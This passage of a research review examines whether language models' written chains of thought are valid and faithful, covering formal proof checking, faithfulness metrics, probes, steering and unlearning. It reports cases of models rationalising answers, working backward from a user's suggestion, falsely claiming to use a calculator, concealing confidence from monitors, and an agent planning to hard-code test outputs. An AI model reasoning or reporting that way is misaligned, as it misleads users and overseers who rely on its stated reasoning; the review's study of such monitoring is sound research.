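A failed check is also ambiguous. The prover rejected only 2.8% of the simplest steps, which apply a single "if … then" rule, but it rejected 21.5% to 28.7% of steps that combined several inferences or restated a premise in other words. Some of the rejected steps may be wrong, but the pattern suggests that the checker also penalises ordinary ways of writing.

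The prover's second attempt corrected 326 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong, raising average accuracy on ProverQA from 65.0% to 78.8%. Validation contributed to this gain. When the researchers let the prover use all the derivations, including those that had failed validation, it made 89 correct verdicts wrong. In all, 52 of the changed verdicts were wrong, and 41 of these came from contradictory translations, from which the prover could prove whatever it tried first.

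### Which reasoning can be formalised?

In a position paper on constraint problems, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) recommend symbolic methods when people can state the constraints exactly, checking a solution is easier than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Their main example is Sudoku, because a program can check a completed grid quickly even if solving the puzzle takes a long search. They also mention scheduling, product configuration and rule compliance checks.

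Formal checking suits arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and much of mathematics, but not every step in them can be checked. Cornish and colleagues extracted 15,082 steps from mathematical chains and excluded 2,298 (15%) because they were declarations, such as "let x = 5", with nothing to verify. Perrier found that even for grade-school arithmetic, only about 40% to 60% of the correct answers came with a complete typed proof.

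Reasoning in law and medicine is harder to check formally. VeriCoT's pass rates were 15% on tax questions and 25% on biomedical ones. Legal and medical texts contain some exact rules, such as an age limit for a benefit, but the reasoning also depends on exceptions, background knowledge and degrees of evidence. For example, a doctor may sensibly reason that "this rash suggests measles", but the obvious translation into first-order logic is that everyone with this rash has measles, which is false.

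Canoğlu and Qara think their method could extend to reasoning about time, about what is possible or permitted, and about rules that new facts can override, but they haven't tested this. Each kind of reasoning would need a different logic, with its own translator and solver.

Some of the reasoning that matters most for safety consists of plans rather than inferences, as when a coding agent writes "I'll hard-code the expected outputs". A translator could turn that sentence into a formula, but there would be no inference for the solver to check, and the problem with the plan isn't a logical one.

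## Is a logically valid chain of thought a faithful one?

A formal check covers only the written steps. If two models write the same valid derivation, it passes for both, even if only one of them used it to reach its answer.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026) makes this precise for models trained on synthetic problems. A problem $e_1$ leads to an intermediate result $e_2 = f_1(e_1)$, which leads to the solution $f_2(e_2)$. A model that has written $e_2$ still has the problem in front of it, so its solution is some function $\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2)$ of both. If $f$ is the direct route from problem to solution, the two pure cases are

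$$\text{stepwise: } \hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2), \qquad \text{skip-step: } \hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f(e_1)$$

For example, suppose $f_1$ doubles a number and $f_2$ adds 3. Given 4, both kinds of model write the same text, 8 and then 11. If an experimenter replaces the 8 with a 10, the stepwise model answers 13, but the skip-step model still answers 11.

An invalid chain can also be faithful. Suppose a model triples 4 by mistake and writes 12, then adds 3 to whatever it has written and writes 15. Its text accurately records what it did. The paper's definition of perfect faithfulness would exclude this model because the definition also requires the first step to be correct.

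### The four combinations

The triangle problem from earlier, with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, can illustrate all four combinations of validity and faithfulness.

| Combination | What the model writes | How it got the answer | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and faithful | The third side is 13 cm, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm, so B | It worked out the third side and added | Passes |
| Valid but rationalised | The same text | The user's remark settled on B before the first line | Passes |
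| Invalid but faithful (an honest error) | The perimeter is 5 + 12 = 17 cm, so A | It added the two lengths in the question | Fails |
| Invalid and unfaithful | The third side is √(25 + 144) = 15 cm, and 5 + 12 + 15 = 32 cm, so C | The user suggested C, and the model chose a third side to fit | Fails |

Neither validity nor faithfulness guarantees the other, but the two can be correlated. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, unfaithful traces were more common among wrong answers, though the annotators also found many wrong answers with faithful traces.

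Angdembay and colleagues give a real example of a trace that could be valid but rationalised. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra problem. When given a hint towards the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. The model might have solved the problem on another attempt without the hint, so this derivation could be genuine. A proof checker couldn't determine whether it is, because the derivation is the same either way.

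### Does a typed proof certify faithfulness?

Perrier makes a stronger claim for formal checking, arguing that converting a chain of thought into a well-typed proof gives a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness".

Perrier's main evidence is a comparison between the certified programs and the model's natural-language reasoning. In 43% of cases, every operation in the program matched a line of the reasoning, and in another 38%, at least half did. But the model produced both texts, so their agreement shows only that its outputs are consistent, and the skip-step model above would easily pass such a test. Perrier also points out that certified solutions are correct much more often, and takes this as a sign that faithfulness comes in degrees. But this result measures accuracy, which doesn't distinguish faithful reasoning from a rationalisation of a correct answer.

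The programs' format allows rationalisation. GPT-5 writes the premises, operations and answer of each program. If it already had 187 as the number of raspberries, it could write 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187 to justify that answer, and the types would still match.

The claim that a valid chain of thought is faithful is much stronger for a system that computes the answer from the checked chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain of thought. In Faithful CoT, where an interpreter runs the model's program, the last stage has no such shortcut because the interpreter receives only the program, so the program causes the answer.

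Even there, the faithfulness comes from running the program, not from checking it. The program 6 + 20 + 67 is mistaken, but it fully explains why the system returned 93. The type check can add a requirement that the answer be connected to the numbers in the question. Without it, the model could write a program that just prints 187, and running that program would reveal nothing about how the model reached the answer. So in the best case for Perrier's claim, execution makes the chain the cause of the answer, and the check helps ensure that there is a chain, but neither shows why the model wrote that particular program.

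### Comparing what supports a step with what the model uses

Liu and colleagues combine the logical structure of a chain of thought with a measure of how much the model depends on each part. Researchers need both to find out whether a model relies on the steps that justify its answer.

They first build a graph of which steps support which. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the finished solution and, for each step, lists a minimal set of earlier steps from which that step follows, given the question. This set is the step's *support*. Two other language models extracted very similar graphs from the same solutions, with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.95 for the connections.

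They then measure how the model's predictions change as it loses access to earlier steps. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For a question $q$,

$$D_1 = \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, \text{all earlier steps}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, \text{support})\big)$$

$$D_2 = \sum \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, \text{support}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

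The sums run over the tokens of every step and of the answer, and each prediction also uses the earlier tokens of the same step. The total dependence on earlier steps is $D = D_1 + D_2$, where $D_2$ is the part that the support explains and $D_1$ is the rest. Liu and colleagues calculate the unfaithfulness score, $D_1/D$, for the whole chain or for the answer alone.

In the triangle example, suppose a model writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds that the area is 5 × 12 / 2 = 30 cm², and concludes that the perimeter is 30 cm, option B. The perimeter follows from the third side and the question, so the third side is the support. The area is irrelevant, although its value is also 30. The table gives invented probabilities of B for two models that both write this text.

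| Earlier steps available | Model that adds the sides | Model that copies the 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Third side and area | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Third side only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $D_1$ for the answer | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| $D_2$ for the answer | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Unfaithfulness | 10% | 87% |

With all other options grouped into one outcome, $D_1$ for the model that adds is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) = 0.09. Every statement in the text is true and the conclusion follows, so both models would pass a formal check.

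The measure works less well when the question itself determines the answer. If the user's remark points to B, that remark is present in all three rows, and the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95. $D_1$ and $D_2$ are then both close to 0.001, so their ratio means little. Honest errors are also a problem. An invalid step doesn't follow from any set of earlier steps, so by the strict definition it has no support. In practice, the language model that builds the graph has to guess which steps it was meant to follow from.

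### What the measure finds

Liu and colleagues tested the score by giving Qwen3-30B private information and telling the model not to disclose it. When they gave the model its own earlier answer and attributed it to an expert, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH (competition problems), from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder Omni-MATH-2, and from 5.5% to 7.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. The score for the whole chain didn't rise, but it rose by about 1 point on the mathematics problems and 7 on the multi-hop questions when they supplied an outline of the solution instead.

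The score therefore changes roughly where it should, but the changes are small for a model told to conceal something. The model could also reach the expert's answer unaided, so the hint may often have made no difference.

In a harder test, Liu and colleagues told the model that its answer was wrong and kept only the cases where it changed its answer. They report that both unfaithfulness scores rose. On MATH, however, the score for the answer rose only from 0.8% (standard error 0.5 points) to 1.3% (0.9 points), and the score for the whole chain barely changed. The effect was much clearer for Ministral-3-8B on the multi-hop questions, where the score for the answer rose from 15% to 33%.

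Liu and colleagues also found only a weak or inconsistent relationship between unfaithfulness and correctness. They measured it with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. For the answer step in Qwen3-30B, delta was −0.12 on both mathematics datasets and 0.25 on the multi-hop questions. For the whole chain, the signs were reversed, with deltas of 0.19 and 0.15 on the mathematics datasets and −0.18 on the multi-hop questions.

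On mathematics alone, "inconsistent" overstates how much the whole-chain result varies. Delta was positive in all six combinations of model and dataset, but always between 0.14 and 0.22. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61 for identifying wrong answers, which is only somewhat better than chance, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a chain is faithful by this measure.

The link is weaker here than in the human labels of *FaithCoT-Bench*. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it fits the suspicion that annotators judge reasoning more harshly when the answer is wrong. The model's uncertainty about an answer did track the answer's unfaithfulness (rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80).

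### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

A verifier or a judge works from the text, so it can help assess faithfulness only if the text shows which steps influenced the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*.

They borrow a quantity from reinforcement learning called *advantage*. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ the same probability once it has also written step $a$. The advantage of the step is

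$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

The researchers estimate both probabilities by sampling 50 continuations from the model at each point. A step is *consequential* if it changes the probability by more than 0.1, after allowing for sampling error.

In one geometry problem, the model's chain of thought contains two sentences that raise a possible mistake and look equally important. After the first, the model rechecks the problem setup, and the probability doesn't change. After the second, it checks the coordinates of point A and finds a sign error, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%.

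Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models of the same size or larger to identify these steps from the text, and then fine-tuned the same models for the task. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing gets about 0.02. Because the labels are estimates, even a perfect detector would get only about 0.5 to 0.6.

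The best model without fine-tuning scored about a ninth of that ceiling. Fine-tuned models reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on those with right answers. Part of this difference may be superficial, since models often commit to a wrong answer in the last line, which is easy to spot. The low score on right answers is more informative, because most steps in a correct solution are valid, so a reader can't use validity to choose between them. Larger judges from other companies might do better.

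A step with no advantage can still be essential. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each part of the evaluation is necessary, but writing it down doesn't change the chance of a correct answer, because the model was certain to write something equivalent. They estimate this chance by letting the model finish its reasoning, so a high estimate at the start shows that the model will reliably reach the answer, but it may still need every step to do so. This qualifies their conclusion about responses in which the right answer was likely from the first step onwards. The share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on, and they infer that the model had "effectively solved" these problems before it began.

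The measure is more informative when the same questions are asked with and without a hint. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses contained a consequential step. With a hint that the person was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. In most of the responses given with the hint, no step measurably affected the verdict, although the reasoning still read like deliberation.

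### One word for several properties

Much of the confusion between validity and faithfulness comes from the word "faithfulness" itself. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tests language models as judges of "faithfulness", which it divides into *causality* (each step follows logically from the ones before it) and *coverage* (no essential step is missing).

They built the benchmark from PRM800K, a collection of math solutions with labels for individual steps. In some solutions they replaced a step with one that doesn't follow, and in others they deleted steps. Judges had to decide whether a solution contained a bad step, find it if so, and rate coverage from 0 to 4. Finding the bad step was substantially harder than noticing there was one, and judges consistently overrated the coverage of solutions with missing steps.

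These results are useful evidence of how well a language model can check an argument. But the test doesn't involve the model that wrote the solution, so "causality" here means what other researchers call validity, and "coverage" means the completeness of the argument. A thorough rationalisation would score perfectly on both, while a short but accurate record of a model going straight to the answer would fail on coverage.

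Other definitions fall in between. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times before producing each token, calls a process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally coupled to the answer. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) perturbs steps to measure "intra-chain faithfulness", meaning whether later steps actually depend on earlier ones. The judge instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* define faithfulness by the model's internal computation, but also count "logically weak" steps as a sign of unfaithfulness.

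The table applies each definition to two of the triangle traces.

| Source | What "faithful" requires | Valid but rationalised | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C2-Faith* | Steps follow and none is missing | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Perrier | The steps form a well-typed program | Faithful | Faithful, if the types fit |
| *FACT-E* | Later steps depend on earlier ones | Could be either | Could be faithful |
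| *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* | Correct procedure that causes the answer | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| *FaithCoT-Bench* | The text reflects the internal computation | Unfaithful, if the annotator can tell | Faithful, unless it looks like a logical gap |

A detector that does well under the definition in *C2-Faith* could therefore label every rationalisation as faithful and every honest error as unfaithful. Researchers who compare detectors across papers need to check which of these properties the labels record.

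### What a formal check can contribute

A failed check is sometimes direct evidence of unfaithfulness. Suppose the model writes that the third side is 16 cm and concludes that the perimeter is 30 cm. The written lengths add up to 33 cm, so the answer can't have come from those steps alone. The model either corrected an error without writing the correction or got the 30 from somewhere else. This inference is strongest when the final answer is right but the written steps lead to a different one. If the answer is also wrong, a simple mistake explains the mismatch just as well.

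Existing data give limited support for using such checks alone. Counting unsupported steps gave weak results, and Angdembay and colleagues found that the shape of the graph of premises did not significantly improve detection. They used a language model rather than a solver to judge whether each step followed, so a stricter check might find more cases like the 16 cm triangle.

Formal methods seem more promising as part of an experiment on the model. A perturbation test usually checks only whether the answer changes after an edit, but a solver can compute what the new answer should be. If an experimenter changes the triangle's third side from 13 cm to 14 cm, a model that uses its written steps should answer 31 cm, while a model that the edit merely disrupts could give any answer. The solver can also identify steps whose removal should not change the answer, such as calculating the triangle's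 area. Liu and colleagues describe NSF-CoT, a system by Pramanik and colleagues that combines logical checks of each step with tests of what influences the answer.

Such an experiment still needs care with capable models. If the model answers 30 cm after the edit, it may not have used the written line at all, or it may have detected that 14 was wrong and recalculated. Experimenters can partly separate these cases by letting the model continue writing, since a model that recalculates will often write down the correction.

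## What do a model's internals show about its written reasoning?

If a model still answers 30 cm after an experimenter changes the triangle's third side, the text may not show whether the model ignored the edited line or silently recalculated. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for the difference in its activations, the numbers it computes at every layer for every token. Most read the *residual stream*, a running vector to which each layer adds its output.

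### What each method can establish

If a probe can predict the final answer from activations recorded before the reasoning starts, those activations already contain information about the answer, but the model may not use it.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found an extreme case in a task about nested brackets. A probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B recovered the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems when it wrote out its own reasoning. The researchers took the depth labels from the written steps, so the probe may have recovered information already stated in the text, but either way the model failed with that information in its activations.

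To test whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change the model's activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, for example between the runs of the triangle example with and without the user's remark. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations, such as one that separates "yes" answers from "no" answers. Both methods can show that a change inside the model affects its output, but the change may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself.

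An activation vector mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the vector $r$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$r \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, called *features*, and $a$ contains their strengths. For any one input, nearly all of these strengths are zero. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, so the name is an interpretation.

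An attribution graph maps which features contributed to which others between the prompt and one output token. It gives the most detailed account of a single answer, but that account starts as a hypothesis, which researchers test by boosting, suppressing or swapping features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) consider such graphs more conclusive than behavioural tests, but too laborious to apply beyond individual examples.

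### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A user says they worked out 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, by hand and got 4, and asks the model to check. The model writes that the cosine is 0.8, multiplies it by 5 and confirms the 4. The graph shows that the model got 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer to a value that would give 4 when multiplied by 5. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

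The researchers call this motivated reasoning and contrast it with two other patterns. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* summarizes one in which the user doesn't suggest an answer and the model writes that it used a calculator, although the graph shows that it guessed. In the other, on an easier problem, the graph matched the written steps.

A hint test could have shown that the user's remark changed the answer, but the graph also shows where the influence entered the calculation. A perturbation test might have rated this chain as faithful, even though the chain misrepresents how the model got 0.8. If an experimenter had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have multiplied by 5 and answered 3, because the last step could depend on the number before it.

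Researchers can prove that this mechanism exists with a few hand-picked prompts, but to measure how often it occurs, they need methods that are practical to run on thousands of traces.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer at the last token before the reasoning starts, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of two-option question. Their probe is the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no":

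$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

They scored a new question by the cosine similarity between its activations and $w$. The AUROC here is the chance that a random "yes" question scores above a random "no" question. The averages below are calculated from the individual models' results.

| Task | Average AUROC | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
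| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The results only loosely support Cox and colleagues' conclusion that the probe works less well where the model needs its reasoning more. Reasoning helps about as much on the sports questions as on the logic questions, yet the probe does much better on sports. Among the five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on the logic questions (24 points) and also had the highest probe AUROC on them (0.878).

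To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of $w$ to the activations at every token after the prompt. For every model and task, this changed the answer more often than adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction. In one sports question, steering towards "yes" made a model write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answer accordingly. In other cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

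Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, so some of the effect may come from directly biasing the choice between the options. They acknowledge this problem. In the Messi case, the false premise could itself have caused the new answer. They argue against this explanation by pointing to cases where the conclusion didn't follow from the stated reasoning, but those are also the cases that a direct bias on the answer would best explain. The same steering had little success on one reasoning model.

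The researchers call the early answer "pre-committed", which is too strong a term for some of their own data. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly. Yet when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed its answer more than half the time. The information present at the start predicts the model's answer when nobody alters its reasoning, but the written reasoning can still change that answer.

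### Early answers in reasoning models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the chains of thought of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. They predicted each final answer from successive portions of the reasoning in three ways:

- a probe that combines the activations of all the tokens so far
- cutting off the reasoning and forcing the model to answer
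- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads the text so far and either names the answer the model has settled on or reports that there isn't one yet.

An ordinary linear probe on a single token did hardly better than chance, probably because no single token consistently holds the answer.

On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and generally improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the two benchmarks.

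Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. For example, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, even though the probe gave option B over 90% from the start.

Another example shows why high confidence doesn't mean that the model has finished reasoning. Asked about the output of some Python code, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about an older version of the language until the probe's confidence in answer B reached 90%. Its reasoning then turned to the fact that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. On an easy question, the same kind of check would usually leave the answer unchanged, and the reasoning would look performative. The monitor's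 instructions also discouraged it from solving the question itself, so it couldn't predict an answer until the text revealed one. The gap between the probe and the monitor is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't disclose its confidence, but weaker evidence that the deliberation is a pretence.

The researchers also counted moments when a model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of the steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above, and 4.5% in the others. This supports the view that such moments often reflect real uncertainty, but the paper's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is too strong for a ratio of about two to one. The moments didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

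Stopping the model early is a more practical way to test whether the remaining text matters. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. On the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens, so much of the text was unnecessary there too.

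### Is the probe reading a decision or the next word?

A probe that predicts a model's final answer might be detecting the word the model is about to write rather than a decision. Just before a model writes "osmosis", its activations must contain what it needs to produce that word, whether or not osmosis will be its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, 2026) therefore trained two probes of the same design at the same positions, one to predict the candidate the model was about to mention and one to predict its final answer.

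They used synthetic logic problems with several candidate answers, and read the activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6%. To compare the two, the researchers subtract each probe's baseline and then take the difference:

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

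The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.58. The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was at chance (18%) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86% one token before.

This doesn't overturn the results from *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, with its thinking mode on and a probe that reads all the tokens so far, and they could decode the final answer much better than the next mention. The model, questions and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so the researchers can't tell which change reversed the result. One plausible explanation is that a model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question but has to work out the synthetic problems. A study that reports an early answer should include the comparison with the next mention.

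### Swapping and removing features

Probes can't show whether reasoning changes the computation that leads to the answer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried to test this by combining sparse autoencoders with activation patching. They gave two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, both with a chain-of-thought prompt and with the question alone. They then replaced some features in the plain run with their values from the chain-of-thought run and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer:

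$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer})$$

The swap raised this probability significantly in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one. The researchers also patched randomly chosen features for comparison and found that the useful information was spread widely across features rather than concentrated in those that differed most between the two runs.

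Chen and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in sufficiently large models. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples that the plain prompt lacked, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the input, so the swapped features may reflect the examples. Even if the features came from reasoning, a higher probability of the right answer would show only that they are useful, not that a written explanation describes them.

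Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, run the intervention in the other direction. They record which features are active when a model answers directly and which are active when it answers after reasoning, using a single autoencoder so that the features are comparable. They then remove the shared features from the direct run. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $r$ the original activations and $r'$ the activations without the shared features, the score is

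$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r')$$

In tests on five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability substantially, while removing the same number of random features from outside the shared set had almost no effect. The amount of overlap between the two runs predicted the size of this drop ($\Delta p$) poorly. A trace with above-median overlap was only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median $\Delta p$.

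This is a useful warning about methods that only compare representations. But Wang and colleagues interpret a high $\Delta p$ as evidence of a faithful chain of thought, and a rationalisation could also produce a high $\Delta p$. They included only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and they recorded activations at the answer itself. Features that represent "the answer is B" would then be active in both runs, and removing them would lower the probability of B whatever the written steps were. The shared features also had nearly the same effect as an equal number of the strongest features in the direct run, so the method may mostly select features that are important to any answer.

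### Task difficulty and the role of the text

Jia and Mu ask a narrower question, which is whether the written reasoning constrains the answer at all. They take a problem that a model has solved, plant an error in one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue writing. The model can follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it openly or carry on as if it weren't there. The results for 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B were:

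| Task | Original accuracy | Ignores the error | Corrects it openly | Follows it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Only the last column is robust. Two human annotators agreed completely on which of 500 continuations belonged in it. But among continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the share counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that labelled them.

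The models relied more on the written reasoning when the task was harder for them. Across 29 MMLU subjects with the same format and the same kinds of planted error, the share of cases in which they followed the error ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. *Reasoning Theater* similarly found that the written reasoning tracked the probe more closely on harder questions. The two experiments use very different methods, so their agreement makes the general pattern more credible.

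Jia and Mu claim that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains, and the type of error for only 0.8%. Their own figures suggest that the type of error matters much more on at least one task than it does on average. On BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic, errors written in words, such as a confident claim that another answer is correct, led to a wrong answer at most 24.2% of the time, while numerical errors did so 64.5% of the time.

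The researchers also trained a probe on Gemma's activations to predict which of the three behaviours would occur. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75.0% when they replaced their keyword-based labels with better ones. The old labels had partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had planted. Steering along the probe's direction did not change the behaviour in 11,556 attempts. Steering along eight directions at once changed the behaviour in about a quarter of the cases where the model would otherwise have followed the error.

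They see a dilemma for monitoring. On easy tasks the reasoning doesn't determine the answer, so reading it reveals little, and on hard tasks the model follows an error before a monitor can step in. The claim about hard tasks seems too pessimistic, because if the answer depends on the written reasoning, a monitor that reads it before anyone acts on the answer has a real chance of finding the error.

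### Does the influence of a step fade along the chain?

Ye and colleagues measure how the effect of a corrupted step depends on its position. They start from the model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Their measure of confidence is the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing logit, divided by a constant $S$ that adjusts for differences between models:

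$$\text{LD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{best other}}}{S}, \qquad \text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

If corrupting a step reduces the margin from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the corruption increased the model's confidence in the correct answer.

On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both scored above 96, so their answers depended heavily on their written reasoning. Gemma-2-9B scored −52.5 on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, although it answered 99% of them correctly. Its written reasoning seems to have interfered with answers the model could reach without it.

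The high GSM8K scores look inconsistent with Jia and Mu's finding that Gemma ignored nearly all planted errors on the same dataset. Apart from the difference in models, the likely reason is that Ye and colleagues cut off the chain after the corrupted step and read the answer immediately, while Jia and Mu let the model keep writing. An answer that depends on the text can still recover if the model is able to redo the calculation.

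The main result is a "reasoning horizon", the step whose corruption has the greatest average effect. It falls 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and the researchers conclude that later steps have little influence on the answer or even a negative one. But the GSM8K chains had about six steps, with the horizon at step five, so only one step came after it. The method also deletes everything after the corrupted step, so it never tests a late step with the rest of the chain intact. The finding is more convincing as a description of short chains, where the last line often just restates a result, than as evidence that the final fifth of a long chain has no effect on the answer.

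### Unlearning the knowledge behind a step

A model can often rebuild a step deleted from its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore try to remove the knowledge behind the step from the model's parameters. Zaman and Srivastava later used this method on reasoning traces that did not mention a hint in the prompt.

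In an invented example, a model is asked which animal must surface to breathe, and it picks the dolphin. One of its reasoning steps is "Dolphins are mammals". The researchers train a copy of the model to make this sentence less likely, then ask the copy for an answer without any reasoning. If the copy picks the trout, the knowledge in that step was supporting the original answer.

Sun and colleagues write out the training objective for this. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the copy gives the step, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. The loss is then

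$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})\right]$$

with $\beta = 0.1$. It falls as $\rho$ falls, so training makes the copy less likely to write the step. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions for steps from other questions. Tutek and colleagues update only one matrix in each layer, in a part of the network where earlier work found that models store facts.

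If $y$ is the original answer, $M$ the original model, and $y^{(i)*}$ the answer from the copy $M^{(i)*}$ that has unlearned step $i$, the two scores are

$$\text{ff}_{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i : y \neq y^{(i)*}\right], \qquad \text{ff}_{\text{soft}}^{(i)} = p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)*})$$

Under the hard score, a whole chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. The soft score measures how much each step matters by how far unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer. If the probability of "dolphin" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when a step is unlearned, the soft score for that step is 0.55.

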